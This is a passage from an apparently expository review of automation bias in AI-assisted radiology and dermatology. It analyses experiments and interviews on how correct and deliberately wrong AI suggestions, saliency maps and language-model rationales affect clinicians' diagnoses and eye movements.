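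The researchers made up the AI's recommendations. Participants heard that the AI was 90% accurate, and then each received one correct and one incorrect recommendation. The image and measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone who went back to them could catch the error. The table gives the share of final diagnoses that were correct.

| Participants | Image only | Right advice | Wrong advice |
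|---|---|---|---|
| 26 medical students | 81% | 87% | 46% |
| 21 first-year doctors | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| 12 experienced radiologists | 83% | 83% | 67% |

In the think-aloud transcripts, 36 of the 44 beginners in the wrong-advice results first voiced the right diagnosis, but only 24 ended with it. At least 12 therefore made a harmful switch, a change from a right first judgment to a wrong one. Fewer people switched from wrong to right after right advice, partly because only 8 of 42 started out wrong. At least 4 of those 8 corrected themselves.

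Half of the advice was wrong, far more than in a usable product. Jussupow and colleagues estimate that the beginners would have reached about 87% accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time, compared with 77% on their own. They also argue that physicians and AI together do better than AI alone, but their estimate for beginners does not support this, since 87% is below the AI's 90%.

The radiologists' drop from 83% to 67% is a difference of two people, which is too few to establish how experience affects resistance to bad advice. Their transcripts are more informative. Unlike some beginners, no radiologist based a diagnosis on the AI's recommendation, but the radiologists more often ignored the AI when it correctly contradicted them.

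### Self-monitoring and system monitoring

Jussupow and colleagues explain these outcomes by how physicians monitored themselves and the AI. Self-monitoring is a person's assessment of how well they are handling the task, and system monitoring is their assessment of how well the AI is handling it. Either assessment can be based on a general belief ("I'm not an expert", "the AI has learned this") or on the evidence in the case ("my diagnosis doesn't fit this measurement", "the AI may be reacting to that one").

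Two participants who received the same wrong advice illustrate the difference. Both had concluded that the patient had COPD when they noticed that the AI recommended "NO COPD". One wondered aloud how accurate she and the tool were. She described herself as a non-expert, said that in a clinic she would ask a specialist, and changed her answer to match the AI. She had monitored both herself and the system, but only through her beliefs about their accuracy, and never went back to the image.

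The other participant recalled deliberately making her diagnosis without looking at the AI. She then went over the image "again and again from top to bottom". She conceded that the air pockets were less striking than in the previous patient, which counted in the AI's favour, but the lung still did not look normal to her. She kept her diagnosis, which was correct.

In several patterns between these two, clinicians examine the evidence for one side only. The table lists all the patterns that Jussupow and colleagues identified.

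| Pattern | What the physician did | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Data-based confirmation | Formed a view from the data, then found that the AI agreed | Both are wrong |
| AI-based confirmation | Built the diagnosis on the AI's advice | The AI is wrong |
| Ignoring the AI | Kept the first view without rechecking | The first view is wrong |
| Favouring the AI | Adopted the advice without rechecking | The AI is wrong |
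| Self-justification | Rechecked only the reasons for the first view | The first view is wrong |
| Supporting the AI | Looked for evidence that the AI was right | The AI is wrong |
| Explaining away | Looked for a fault in the AI | The first view is wrong |
| Active consideration | Rechecked the evidence for both | The evidence itself misleads |

Favouring the AI and building on its advice are forms of acceptance, and ignoring the AI is dismissal. Active consideration comes closest to reflective engagement. The remaining patterns are harder for an observer to recognise, because the physician still inspects the image or the data. One participant had listed several signs of COPD when he saw the AI's wrong "NO COPD". He looked at the evidence again but made a harmful switch to emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can occur in COPD, because that diagnosis let him agree with the AI without calling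 the patient healthy.

Other participants rejected wrong advice for mistaken reasons. One blamed the AI's error on a particular density measurement, and another assumed that the software had displayed the image incorrectly, but neither explanation was true. They could have rejected good advice just as easily by reasoning this way.

Jussupow and colleagues conclude that only active consideration works whether the advice is right or wrong. This is plausible, but they used the same sessions to identify the patterns and link them to outcomes, so it still needs testing on new participants. Their task was also simpler than scoring a possible cancer. It had a yes-or-no answer, clear-cut cases and a table of numbers to check, whereas a reader with a malignancy score of 8 often has only an ambiguous image to check.

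### Confidence in one's own skill

When the AI contradicted them, physicians who doubted themselves and trusted the system tended to accept its answer, while those who trusted themselves and doubted the system tended to ignore it. In both cases, a strong belief led them to decide without rechecking the data. They went back to the data only when neither belief dominated.

Interviews with 14 radiologists at a German university hospital showed a similar split. The hospital had used an AI tool for almost two years to grade stroke damage on brain scans. Radiologists with low or medium confidence in their diagnostic skill used it as a backup and tried to work out the reason for each disagreement. More confident colleagues tested the tool against their own judgment, quickly dismissed results that contradicted it, and recommended the tool to juniors. Some of the most confident had almost stopped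 using it. However, the interviewers judged each radiologist's confidence partly from these same interviews, which may have made the link between confidence and use of the tool look clearer than it was.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether they will catch an error. In the COPD experiment, beginners who resisted wrong advice rated their own expertise no higher than those who followed it. High confidence after a decision was not a reliable sign of good reasoning either. Physicians who explained away the AI's advice rated their confidence at 3.34 on average, almost the same as the 3.30 of those who had weighed both sides. Those who gave in to the AI averaged only 1.81. Many of them wanted to consult a human expert, which the experiment did not allow, so some of their errors might have been caught in a hospital.

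### Chest X-rays in Thailand

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI developers and researchers in Thailand. The radiologists had between 5 and 33 years' experience, had used AI for chest X-rays for about four years, and read around 31 such images a day. Several of them described the same four steps:

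1. They review the original film.
2. They form a preliminary diagnosis.
3. They consult the AI output.
4. They return to the film to compare the two readings.

In principle, this is close to reflective engagement, because readers form their own reasons before the AI can influence them and then make the comparison on the image. But one radiologist's account suggests that this last step depends on what the AI flags. If it flagged the area she was already concerned about, she said, "then we're done". If it flagged something else, she would investigate that spot. A colleague likewise said that she would recheck a spot she had missed. Neither described searching the unmarked parts of the film again, where a cancer missed by both the reader and the AI would be.

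The radiologists also said that they had learned where their tools tend to fail. Nipple shadows, heart-monitor leads and bones often set off false alarms, and the radiologists rechecked the kinds of findings that the AI often got wrong. They had built up this system monitoring over years, so the COPD experiment, which gave each person only two pieces of advice, could not capture it. False alarms are easier to monitor than missed cancers, because a radiologist sees a false alarm on the screen but learns of a missed cancer only if someone later finds it.

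The online interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers did not show everyone the same image or AI result, so the participants were talking about different tools and situations. "Several" out of 11 radiologists is also too vague to show how common the routine is, even within this group.

### Melanoma in Australia and New Zealand

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma: 17 dermatologists, 6 general practitioners and 7 melanographers, technicians who photograph the skin and pick out suspicious spots. All but four worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used imaging systems with AI, some only for research.

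Experienced clinicians often preferred to look at the AI result after they had decided, even when they felt sure. Some feared that seeing it earlier would sway them. Others enjoyed the reassurance. One melanographer said, "I quite like it when AI agrees with me." A dermatologist reported that he found the AI result reassuring whenever he thought a spot was benign, and that it changed only his confidence.

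Clinicians were undecided in a smaller number of cases, and some then wanted the AI as a second opinion. But one dermatologist said he would cut out a spot that worried him regardless of the AI's score. Missing a melanoma is usually much worse than removing a harmless mole, so a doctor can take a reassuring score seriously and still find it too weak a reason to cancel the procedure.

Several experienced melanographers had noticed newer colleagues using the AI as a guide before making up their own minds. One melanographer admitted that she had relied on it most when she started and still did to some extent. Partridge and colleagues describe a dilemma in which beginners have the most to gain from the AI's help but may be the least able to spot its mistakes, while experts can spot the mistakes but do not much want the help. The researchers also question whether clinicians who use AI mainly to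 confirm a decision they have already made are really collaborating with it.

### Does seeking confirmation count as reflective engagement?

There is a good case that deciding before seeing the AI output can lead to reflective engagement. Such engagement requires clinicians to have their own reasons to compare with the output, and those who decide first have them. They are also surprised when the output conflicts with their decision, and Schön thought surprise set off reflection. Some of the melanoma clinicians treated an AI flag as a prompt to check that they had looked properly.

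Clinicians are also right to feel reassured when an AI tool agrees that a spot is benign, because agreement lowers the risk that it is cancer. Suppose a clinician judges 1,000 spots to be benign, but 20 of them are melanomas. The tool clears 833 of the 980 harmless spots and misses one melanoma in ten, whether or not the clinician missed it too. It therefore clears 2 of the 20 melanomas, and the risk of cancer falls from 2% among all the spots the clinician judged benign to about 0.24% among those the tool also cleared.

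The calculation depends on the AI not making the same mistakes as the clinician. If the AI also misses 10 of the 20 melanomas that the clinician missed, the risk falls only to about 1.2%, but the clinician will feel just as reassured. Clinicians who stop once the AI agrees with them cannot find out whether it shares their mistakes, because they never re-examine the spots that both considered benign.

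The other objection is that clinicians may not be ready to change their minds. One melanographer said the AI might catch something she had not thought of, but added that "if you've done the first part right, that shouldn't be happening". Someone who expects the AI to agree may assume it is wrong when it disagrees and look for a fault in it, like the participants who explained the advice away.

When a clinician consults the AI therefore does not determine whether they engage with it reflectively. A clinician who decides first and then checks the AI engages reflectively with a disagreement if they would reopen the case over it, but not if they check only for reassurance and would keep their decision whatever the result. In the many cases where the clinician and the AI agree, neither routine includes the second inspection that reflective engagement requires, however careful the first one was.

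### From reports to behaviour

A think-aloud transcript is fairly good evidence that a step occurred. If a physician says she is comparing the air pockets with those of the previous patient, she has probably just looked at them. The transcript is weaker evidence that a step did not occur, and weaker still as evidence about causes, as the imaginary display fault shows. In eight of the COPD trials, participants reported not having seen the advice, and Jussupow and colleagues excluded those results.

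Interviews can show what clinicians consider good practice and which situations worry them, but not how often or how carefully they follow their own rules. Neither Partridge and colleagues nor the Thai researchers compared what people said with records of what they did.

Clinicians' claims that they always decide for themselves deserve more doubt than their admissions that they rely on the AI. They have an obvious motive to claim independence, and many ascribed uncritical reliance to others: new melanographers, recent graduates, and doctors afraid to disagree with the AI. They have much less motive to volunteer that they still rely on the tool, or that they stop looking once it agrees with them, so when a clinician says so, it is probably true of at least that clinician.

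## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI suggestions

Few clinicians can know how often a wrong AI score has changed their decisions, so asking them will not produce a reliable figure. Experimenters can count these changes directly by showing readers images with known diagnoses, giving a wrong AI output for some of the images, and recording what the readers decide.

Some researchers invent the AI's advice, as in the COPD experiment. Others alter part of a real program's output, or choose a program that often errs. Inventing or altering the output lets researchers control the number, size and direction of the errors. A program's own errors are more realistic, but some occur on images that also confuse people, so a reader's mistake may come from the image rather than the AI.

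### Harmful and helpful switches

In the most informative experiments, readers record one judgment before they see the AI output and another afterwards. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

harmful switch rate = right first judgments changed to wrong ones ÷ all right first judgments met by wrong AI output

helpful switch rate = wrong first judgments changed to right ones ÷ all wrong first judgments met by right AI output

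Suppose a reader judges 200 cases and the AI is wrong in 60 of them. The counts in this table are invented.

| AI output | First judgment | Cases | Changed after seeing the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 12, all to a wrong judgment |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 112 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 28 | 14, all to the right judgment |

The harmful switch rate is 12 ÷ 48, or 25%, and the helpful switch rate is 14 ÷ 28, or 50%. This reader changed 26 decisions after seeing the AI's output, but the number of correct judgments rose only from 160 to 162, so the totals alone could make the AI's effect look small.

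The rate of harmful switches also depends on the denominator. It is 20% (12 of 60) across all wrong outputs, but 25% (12 of 48) after excluding the 12 cases in which the reader was not right to begin with.

An AI can do more good than harm even when the harmful switch rate is high. If the AI were wrong in only 10 of the 200 cases and both rates stayed the same, this reader would lose 2 correct judgments and gain 19. In the COPD experiment, where half the advice was wrong, the beginners' harmful switch rate was at least 33% and their helpful switch rate was at least 50%, though the helpful rate is based on only eight people.

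Researchers cannot calculate either rate if readers see the AI output from the start. Suppose two such readers each agree with the AI on 20 of its 60 errors. One would have made the same 20 mistakes alone, so the AI had no influence on her, while the other would have judged all 20 cases correctly, so the AI misled him every time. Because their records are identical, a researcher can tell them apart only by knowing what each would have decided without the AI, or at least how similar readers do without it.

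A first judgment provides that comparison, but imperfectly, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at an image again. A few switches would have happened even without the AI.

### The 2023 mammography experiment

Later articles most often quote figures from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In this study, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had set every suggestion themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

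| Readers | Number | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would have seen little difference between beginners and radiologists with 15 years' experience.

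Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so nobody knows how the beginners would have rated the images alone, or how much of their 60-percentage-point fall in accuracy was damage done by the AI. If they could have rated 60% correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they could have rated only 40% correctly, the two figures are reversed. Some wrong answers may also differ from the AI's suggestion, because a reader can reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one.

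Even so, the AI suggestions very likely had some influence, because only extreme differences in difficulty between the mammograms could otherwise explain such a large fall in all three groups.

Less experienced readers also showed more bias when suggestions were too high, which in practice could lead to needless scans or biopsies. On the researchers' measure of bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4, and very experienced readers 1.2.

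*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures to practice. The readers responded to an imaginary product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. More recent experiments have used output from real programs.

### The Milan study

Researchers at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan altered the output of a working AI and also tested whether an explanation would help. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations between March and June 2024. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, two of the six had low experience, two medium and two high, and half of the examinations showed cancer. Each radiologist read the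 whole set three times, at least a month apart:

1. without AI
2. with the AI's suggested category, similar to a BI-RADS category
3. with the suggested category and a saliency map

The researchers moved the AI's suggestion up or down by one category in 30% of the cases, without telling the readers. They wanted errors that were plausible and not obvious.

The researchers also varied when the suggestion appeared. In some cases readers saw it before making their own decision, and the researchers counted agreement with an altered suggestion as automation bias. In others readers saw it after a first reading, and the researchers counted harmful switches, from a correct first judgment to the AI's wrong one, as anchoring bias. That name is confusing because anchoring usually means clinging to one's first impression.

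| When the wrong suggestion appeared | Biased decisions, AI alone | Biased decisions, AI with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first judgment | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Some accounts put the rate that remained with saliency maps at one in five, but the counts are closer to one in six.

The 33.9% is probably lower than the harmful switch rate. Six readers and 60 altered cases make 360 readings, or 180 for each order, so the denominator seems to include cases in which the first judgment was already wrong. On the unaltered cases, readers without AI were right 86.2% of the time. If their first judgments on the altered cases were equally accurate, about 155 of the 180 were right, and the harmful switch rate was about 39%.

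The 36.1%, by contrast, may overstate the AI's influence. Readers who saw the suggestion first had not judged the case earlier in that session, and experienced radiologists often disagree by one category even without an AI. Some of the 65 agreements may therefore have been mistakes the readers would have made anyway. Their unaided readings from a month or more earlier could help identify these, although a radiologist may not give the same borderline case the same category twice.

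The two rates are similar, which weakens the case that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion protects readers. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls deciding first the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. But readers who had first judged correctly abandoned that judgment in about a third of all the altered cases. A first judgment lets researchers see the AI's influence, but in this experiment it did little to reduce that influence.

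The counts also weight all one-category errors equally, though their consequences differ. Moving a harmless finding from category 2 to 3 usually means an early repeat scan. Moving a cancer from 4 to 3 could delay the biopsy that would diagnose it, while a change from 4 to 5 might not alter the next step.

### Did the saliency maps prevent errors?

The maps came from Grad-CAM, a common method for making these coloured overlays. A map could help a reader reject a wrong category by showing that the AI had responded to ordinary tissue. It could also prompt the reader to look again.

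The statistical analysis suggests a smaller effect than a reduction by half. The researchers used models that adjust for other differences, and AuntMinnieEurope gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of a biased decision are the number of biased decisions divided by the number of unbiased ones, so 65 of 180 gives odds of 65 ÷ 115, or 0.57. The adjusted odds ratio for the maps was 0.56, which would lower those odds to about 0.32 and the rate from 36% to about 24%. The same calculation for harmful switches, with an odds ratio of 0.61, also gives about 24%. By these figures, the maps prevented about a third of the biased decisions.

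The order of the readings could explain part of the improvement. If all six radiologists saw the maps in their last round, they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already completed a round in which nearly a third of the AI's suggestions were wrong. They may have become more sceptical of the AI or more familiar with the cases. A month's gap makes individual images harder to remember, but it does not remove a general impression that the AI is unreliable.

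The altered suggestions may also have been easier to spot than real AI errors. The researchers changed the category by hand. If they left the map unchanged, it still reflected the AI's original assessment, and a reader might have noticed that it did not match the category. In a real error, the map and the category come from the same faulty analysis, so they are more likely to agree.

There are other reasons to doubt that heatmaps reliably protect readers. Dratsch and colleagues' invented system also displayed a heatmap, as the images listed by RSNA show, and their readers still did badly when the suggestion was wrong. *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Applied Radiology, 2024) describes an X-ray study in which physicians may have relied too much on AI that pointed to a specific area. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows where the AI responded but not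 why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### A language model that argues for its answer

A language model can give reasons in sentences, which a reader can check against the image more easily than a coloured patch. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital tested what happens when those reasons support the wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes their study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, including tumours and infections, from X-rays and CT, MRI and PET scans.

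RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first chose from a list of possible diagnoses without help. In a second session, they received a suggestion and a written rationale from one of two models, assigned at random. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model that received the images themselves, was right in only 27%, which gave the researchers many wrong suggestions in fluent prose. Because both the model and its input differed, the gap in accuracy does not show how much the written descriptions helped.

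When a suggestion came with a better rationale, readers were less likely to reject it if it was right (odds ratio 0.79), but also more likely to accept it if it was wrong (1.71). If readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions with weaker rationales, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that they accepted about 63% of those with better ones.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. It was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma. The model's rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule extending from the pleura into the space between the ribs, with strong, uneven enhancement from the contrast dye. Four of the five readers who saw this suggestion accepted it.

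If the nodule looked as the model described, a reader who checked that rationale against the scan would have confirmed every feature and could still have accepted the wrong diagnosis. The reader also needed to consider whether a solitary fibrous tumour could have the same features, which takes knowledge that neither the image nor the rationale supplies.

In the other published example, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and three of five readers initially chose a different diagnosis. The model suggested the right one with an excellent rationale, and all three switched to it, a helpful switch rate of 100% for that case. The harmful switch rate for the woman's tumour cannot be calculated from the four acceptances, because some of those readers may have chosen the sarcoma before they saw the suggestion.

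Expert readers were less likely than others to accept a wrong AI suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). If less expert readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions, experts would still have accepted about 35%. RT Medical describes the experts as subspecialised, meaning they had specialist training in the relevant area, while AuntMinnie refers only to reader expertise. More confident readers were also less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but the effect was smaller (odds ratio 0.80).

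The cases came from a teaching collection and were probably harder and less typical than those clinicians normally see. Newer models will also make different mistakes. But there is no obvious reason why a more fluent model's remaining errors would be easier to reject, and the model may give better arguments for them.

### What experience protects against

Readers are most clearly protected against false-positive suggestions that they can check by looking at one place in the image. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on the same 20 scans with and without AI. Some AI marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how many readings of these scans ended with the lowest possible suspicion.

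| Readers | Without AI | With a false-positive mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Inexperienced readers did as well as the most experienced ones until the AI marked something. They could apparently recognise a normal artery on their own, but could not keep to that judgement when the AI marked it as abnormal. A very experienced reader has probably seen the same harmless variation many times and can name it, like the chest radiologist at Urbanside who recognised two marked spots as normal bone. A few changes may have cancelled out in the very experienced group's total, but the group showed no general shift toward the AI.

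Experience protected radiologists less in Milan, where the AI suggested a wrong category for the examination. When the suggestion appeared before their decision, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). A mark on an artery can be plainly wrong, but there may be no single feature that rules out category 4 in favour of category 3, so an expert has less reason to reject the suggestion. With saliency maps, the rates fell to 20.0% for the least experienced pair and about one in six for the most experienced, which narrowed the gap.

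*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions on 15 mammography examinations, with both correct and incorrect AI suggestions. Their decisions were strongly associated with the suggestions. Average errors did not differ significantly with experience of reading mammograms, or with familiarity with AI or older detection software.

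These results suggest that experience helps when it gives the reader a specific reason to reject the AI's suggestion, which seniority alone does not guarantee. A chest specialist may know exactly why a shadow is harmless, while an equally senior colleague from another field may have only a general sense that something is wrong with the suggestion.

Readers also need to accept correct advice, as well as resist wrong advice. Someone who ignored every suggestion would have harmful and helpful switch rates of zero. The experienced radiologists in the COPD experiment leaned that way, more often ignoring the AI when it correctly contradicted them. The most experienced readers in the aneurysm study may have been examining each false mark or dismissing marks in general, and their ratings of these scans fit either explanation. To tell which, a researcher would need to measure the same readers' helpful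 switch rate on enough cases that they get wrong at first and the AI gets right.

The evidence that experience helps is most limited for false-negative suggestions. An experienced reader may know many harmless lookalikes, but that knowledge is of little use for finding a cancer the AI has not marked. Dratsch and colleagues report the advantage of experience specifically for suggested categories that were too high.

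### Would the same thing happen in a clinic?

The AI was wrong in 30% of the Milan cases and in 73% of the cases the weaker Seoul model assessed, far more often than a usable product would be. Frequent errors give researchers enough cases to analyse, but readers may notice them and become suspicious. In a clinic, where errors are rare, a reader who has seen hundreds of good suggestions may be less prepared for a bad one. The harmful switch rate could then be higher than in the experiments, even though fewer patients would be affected. Pesapane and colleagues present their results as showing that wrong advice can sway radiologists and that the effect can change, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

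The mix of patients could also influence readers. Half of the Milan examinations showed cancer, whereas most women who attend screening do not have cancer. A radiologist who expects half of the examinations to show cancer may be more willing to believe a high score and to question a low one. The Swedish *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, to examine how a high share of cancers affects readers.

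No patient's treatment depended on these decisions. In an RSNA press statement, Dratsch suggests that feeling accountable for their decisions can reduce readers' automation bias. If so, readers might resist wrong scores better when a real patient is waiting for the result. In practice, they could also ask a colleague or order more images. But radiologists who know that researchers are testing them may take more care than they would near the end of a long list of cases, so it is unclear which way the artificial setting distorts the results.

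The small number of readers is a more definite weakness. The 180 readings behind each Milan rate came from six people, and a radiologist who tends to trust AI will do so in many cases. Thirty decisions from one person therefore contain much less information about radiologists in general than one decision from each of thirty people. Each experience level also had only two readers, whose temperaments may have mattered as much as their years of practice.

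Researchers also cannot tell from a record of decisions whether a reader inspected the image before switching. A reader who changes a correct category to the AI's wrong one may have copied it without looking again, or may have re-examined a borderline mass for two minutes and reached the wrong conclusion.

A score can influence readers even when they have no image to inspect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, with risk estimates that either fitted the case or did not. Such an experiment can measure how much an estimate changes a decision, but the residents could check the estimate only against the written report. Researchers at the University of Nottingham used real mammograms and tracked readers' eye movements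 as well as their decisions. AuntMinnie reports that when the AI gave false-negative suggestions, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% and readers fixed their eyes on fewer points in the images.

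## Where readers look when a score is on the screen

An eye tracker can record whether a reader who switches to a wrong category went back to the image first. Asking the reader will not always settle this, because people remember their own eye movements poorly. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than if they had guessed where someone else might look.

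### What an eye tracker measures

The eye tracker described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) is a small device in front of the screen. Two infrared lights shine on the reader's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and software works out where on the screen the reader is looking. Recent studies of radiologists have used trackers that record gaze 60 to 300 times a second.

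Eyes move across an image in quick jumps called saccades. Between jumps they pause on one spot, often for a quarter to a third of a second. Each pause is called a fixation, and researchers summarise the fixations in a few measures.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation rate | Fixations per second | The rate can stay the same while the eyes go to different places |
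| Fixation duration | Length of a typical fixation | A long pause can mean interest, difficulty or tiredness |
| Coverage | Share of the image within a set distance of the reader's gaze | The result depends on the distance chosen |
| Time on the lesion | Total time the gaze spends in the region of the cancer | A reader can look for a long time and still decide wrongly |
| Time to first fixation | Time before the eyes first reach the lesion | A fast arrival does not guarantee a careful look |

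Coverage, the share of an image that a reader examined, needs the most careful interpretation, because people can notice things slightly away from where they are looking. In one study of faint lung nodules, the area that readers searched effectively had a radius of 3.5 degrees, or nearly 4 cm on a screen 60 cm away. In another, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from where the reader was looking. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* therefore advises caution about any claim that a reader examined a given percentage of an image. Comparing the same readers under two conditions is safer.

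Experts tend to look at less of an image than beginners because they know where disease is likely to be, so low coverage alone is not a sign of carelessness. In one lung study, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, but that area contained 75% of the nodules.

### Three ways to miss a cancer

Eye tracking is most useful for finding out what happened when a reader missed something. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine, two pioneers of the method, divided the nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays into three groups:

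- **Search error:** the reader's eyes never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.
- **Recognition error:** the eyes came that close, but for less than 600 milliseconds, and the reader apparently saw nothing unusual.
- **Decision error:** the eyes stayed for longer than 600 milliseconds, but the reader still did not report a nodule.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so radiologists had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed. But the proportions vary with the type of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively rare in a study of lung CT, and search errors almost never occurred in a virtual fly-through of the colon.

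The 600-millisecond limit is the weakest part of the scheme. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* notes that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single limit may put misses in the wrong group. A reader who stares at a confusing shadow for a second may never have recognised it as a possible nodule. The distinction between looking and not looking is more reliable, although it also depends on a chosen distance from the abnormality.

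A missing AI mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer in three ways. The reader might not search the unmarked area, might pass over the cancer too quickly, or might examine it and call it benign because it is unmarked. The reader has inspected the cancer only in the last case, and telling that reader to look harder would not help much. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives some evidence of this last error. In one experiment, participants more often mistook cancers for benign masses when an incorrect computer cue was present, so the cue had affected their judgment of masses they had already found.

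### The Nottingham experiment

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with the Lunit software, at a display threshold of 10. The researchers had chosen many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

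| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Cancers the AI missed | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Harmless cases the AI marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| Harmless cases the AI marked | Fixation duration | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Published accounts disagree about the last row. AuntMinnie and Pesapane report the shorter fixations on cancers that the AI missed. The conference abstract reports them on harmless cases that the AI marked. So does the full paper, which describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks in a passage quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). On the missed cancers, the reported change is that readers fixated less often, not more briefly.

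Pesapane overstates the eye-tracking data in writing that they "explained the mechanism" behind the fall in sensitivity. The median reader went from finding 10 of the 14 cancers to 5 or 6, while the fixation rate dropped by only 6%. That drop amounts to less than one fixation over 25 seconds, the median time for an examination with no marks.

The rate of 0.47 fixations a second is also surprisingly low, since people usually move their eyes several times a second. At about half a second each, fixations would fill only about a quarter of the reading time. The measure probably leaves out many fixations, perhaps those outside certain parts of the image.

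A small average change could still hide an important one. The lost fixation might have been the only one that would have landed on the cancer, or readers might have looked just as often but in different places. To find out, researchers would have to check whether each reader, while using AI, looked at the cancers they missed with it but found alone. If readers mostly did look at them, the AI changed their decisions more than their search.

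The harmless cases give a reason to take that possibility seriously. Readers wrongly recalled 79% of these women without AI but only 61% with it, even though the software had marked something in every case. If readers had simply followed the marks, they should have recalled more of these women with AI. Experienced readers may have recognised the marked spots as harmless, and low scores may also have reassured them. The earlier example of marks scoring 35, 35 and 10 came from a healthy woman in this experiment. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall in her case without AI, and only two did so with it.

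Readers may also have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which was always the one with AI. This would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened in the two groups of cases that the AI got wrong. Only six cases were both healthy and unmarked, too few to check this well. A general change between rounds is less likely to explain the eye movements, because Taib and colleagues found no change in fixations when the AI was right. The missing marks probably did affect how readers searched, but these averages don't show how much of the 32-point fall came from where they looked.

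### Efficient search or lost vigilance?

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists searched more narrowly and performed better with AI. Twelve breast radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. Half of the examinations had cancer. The software, which AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* identifies as Transpara, scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

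| Average | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time on the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time until the eyes first reached the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |

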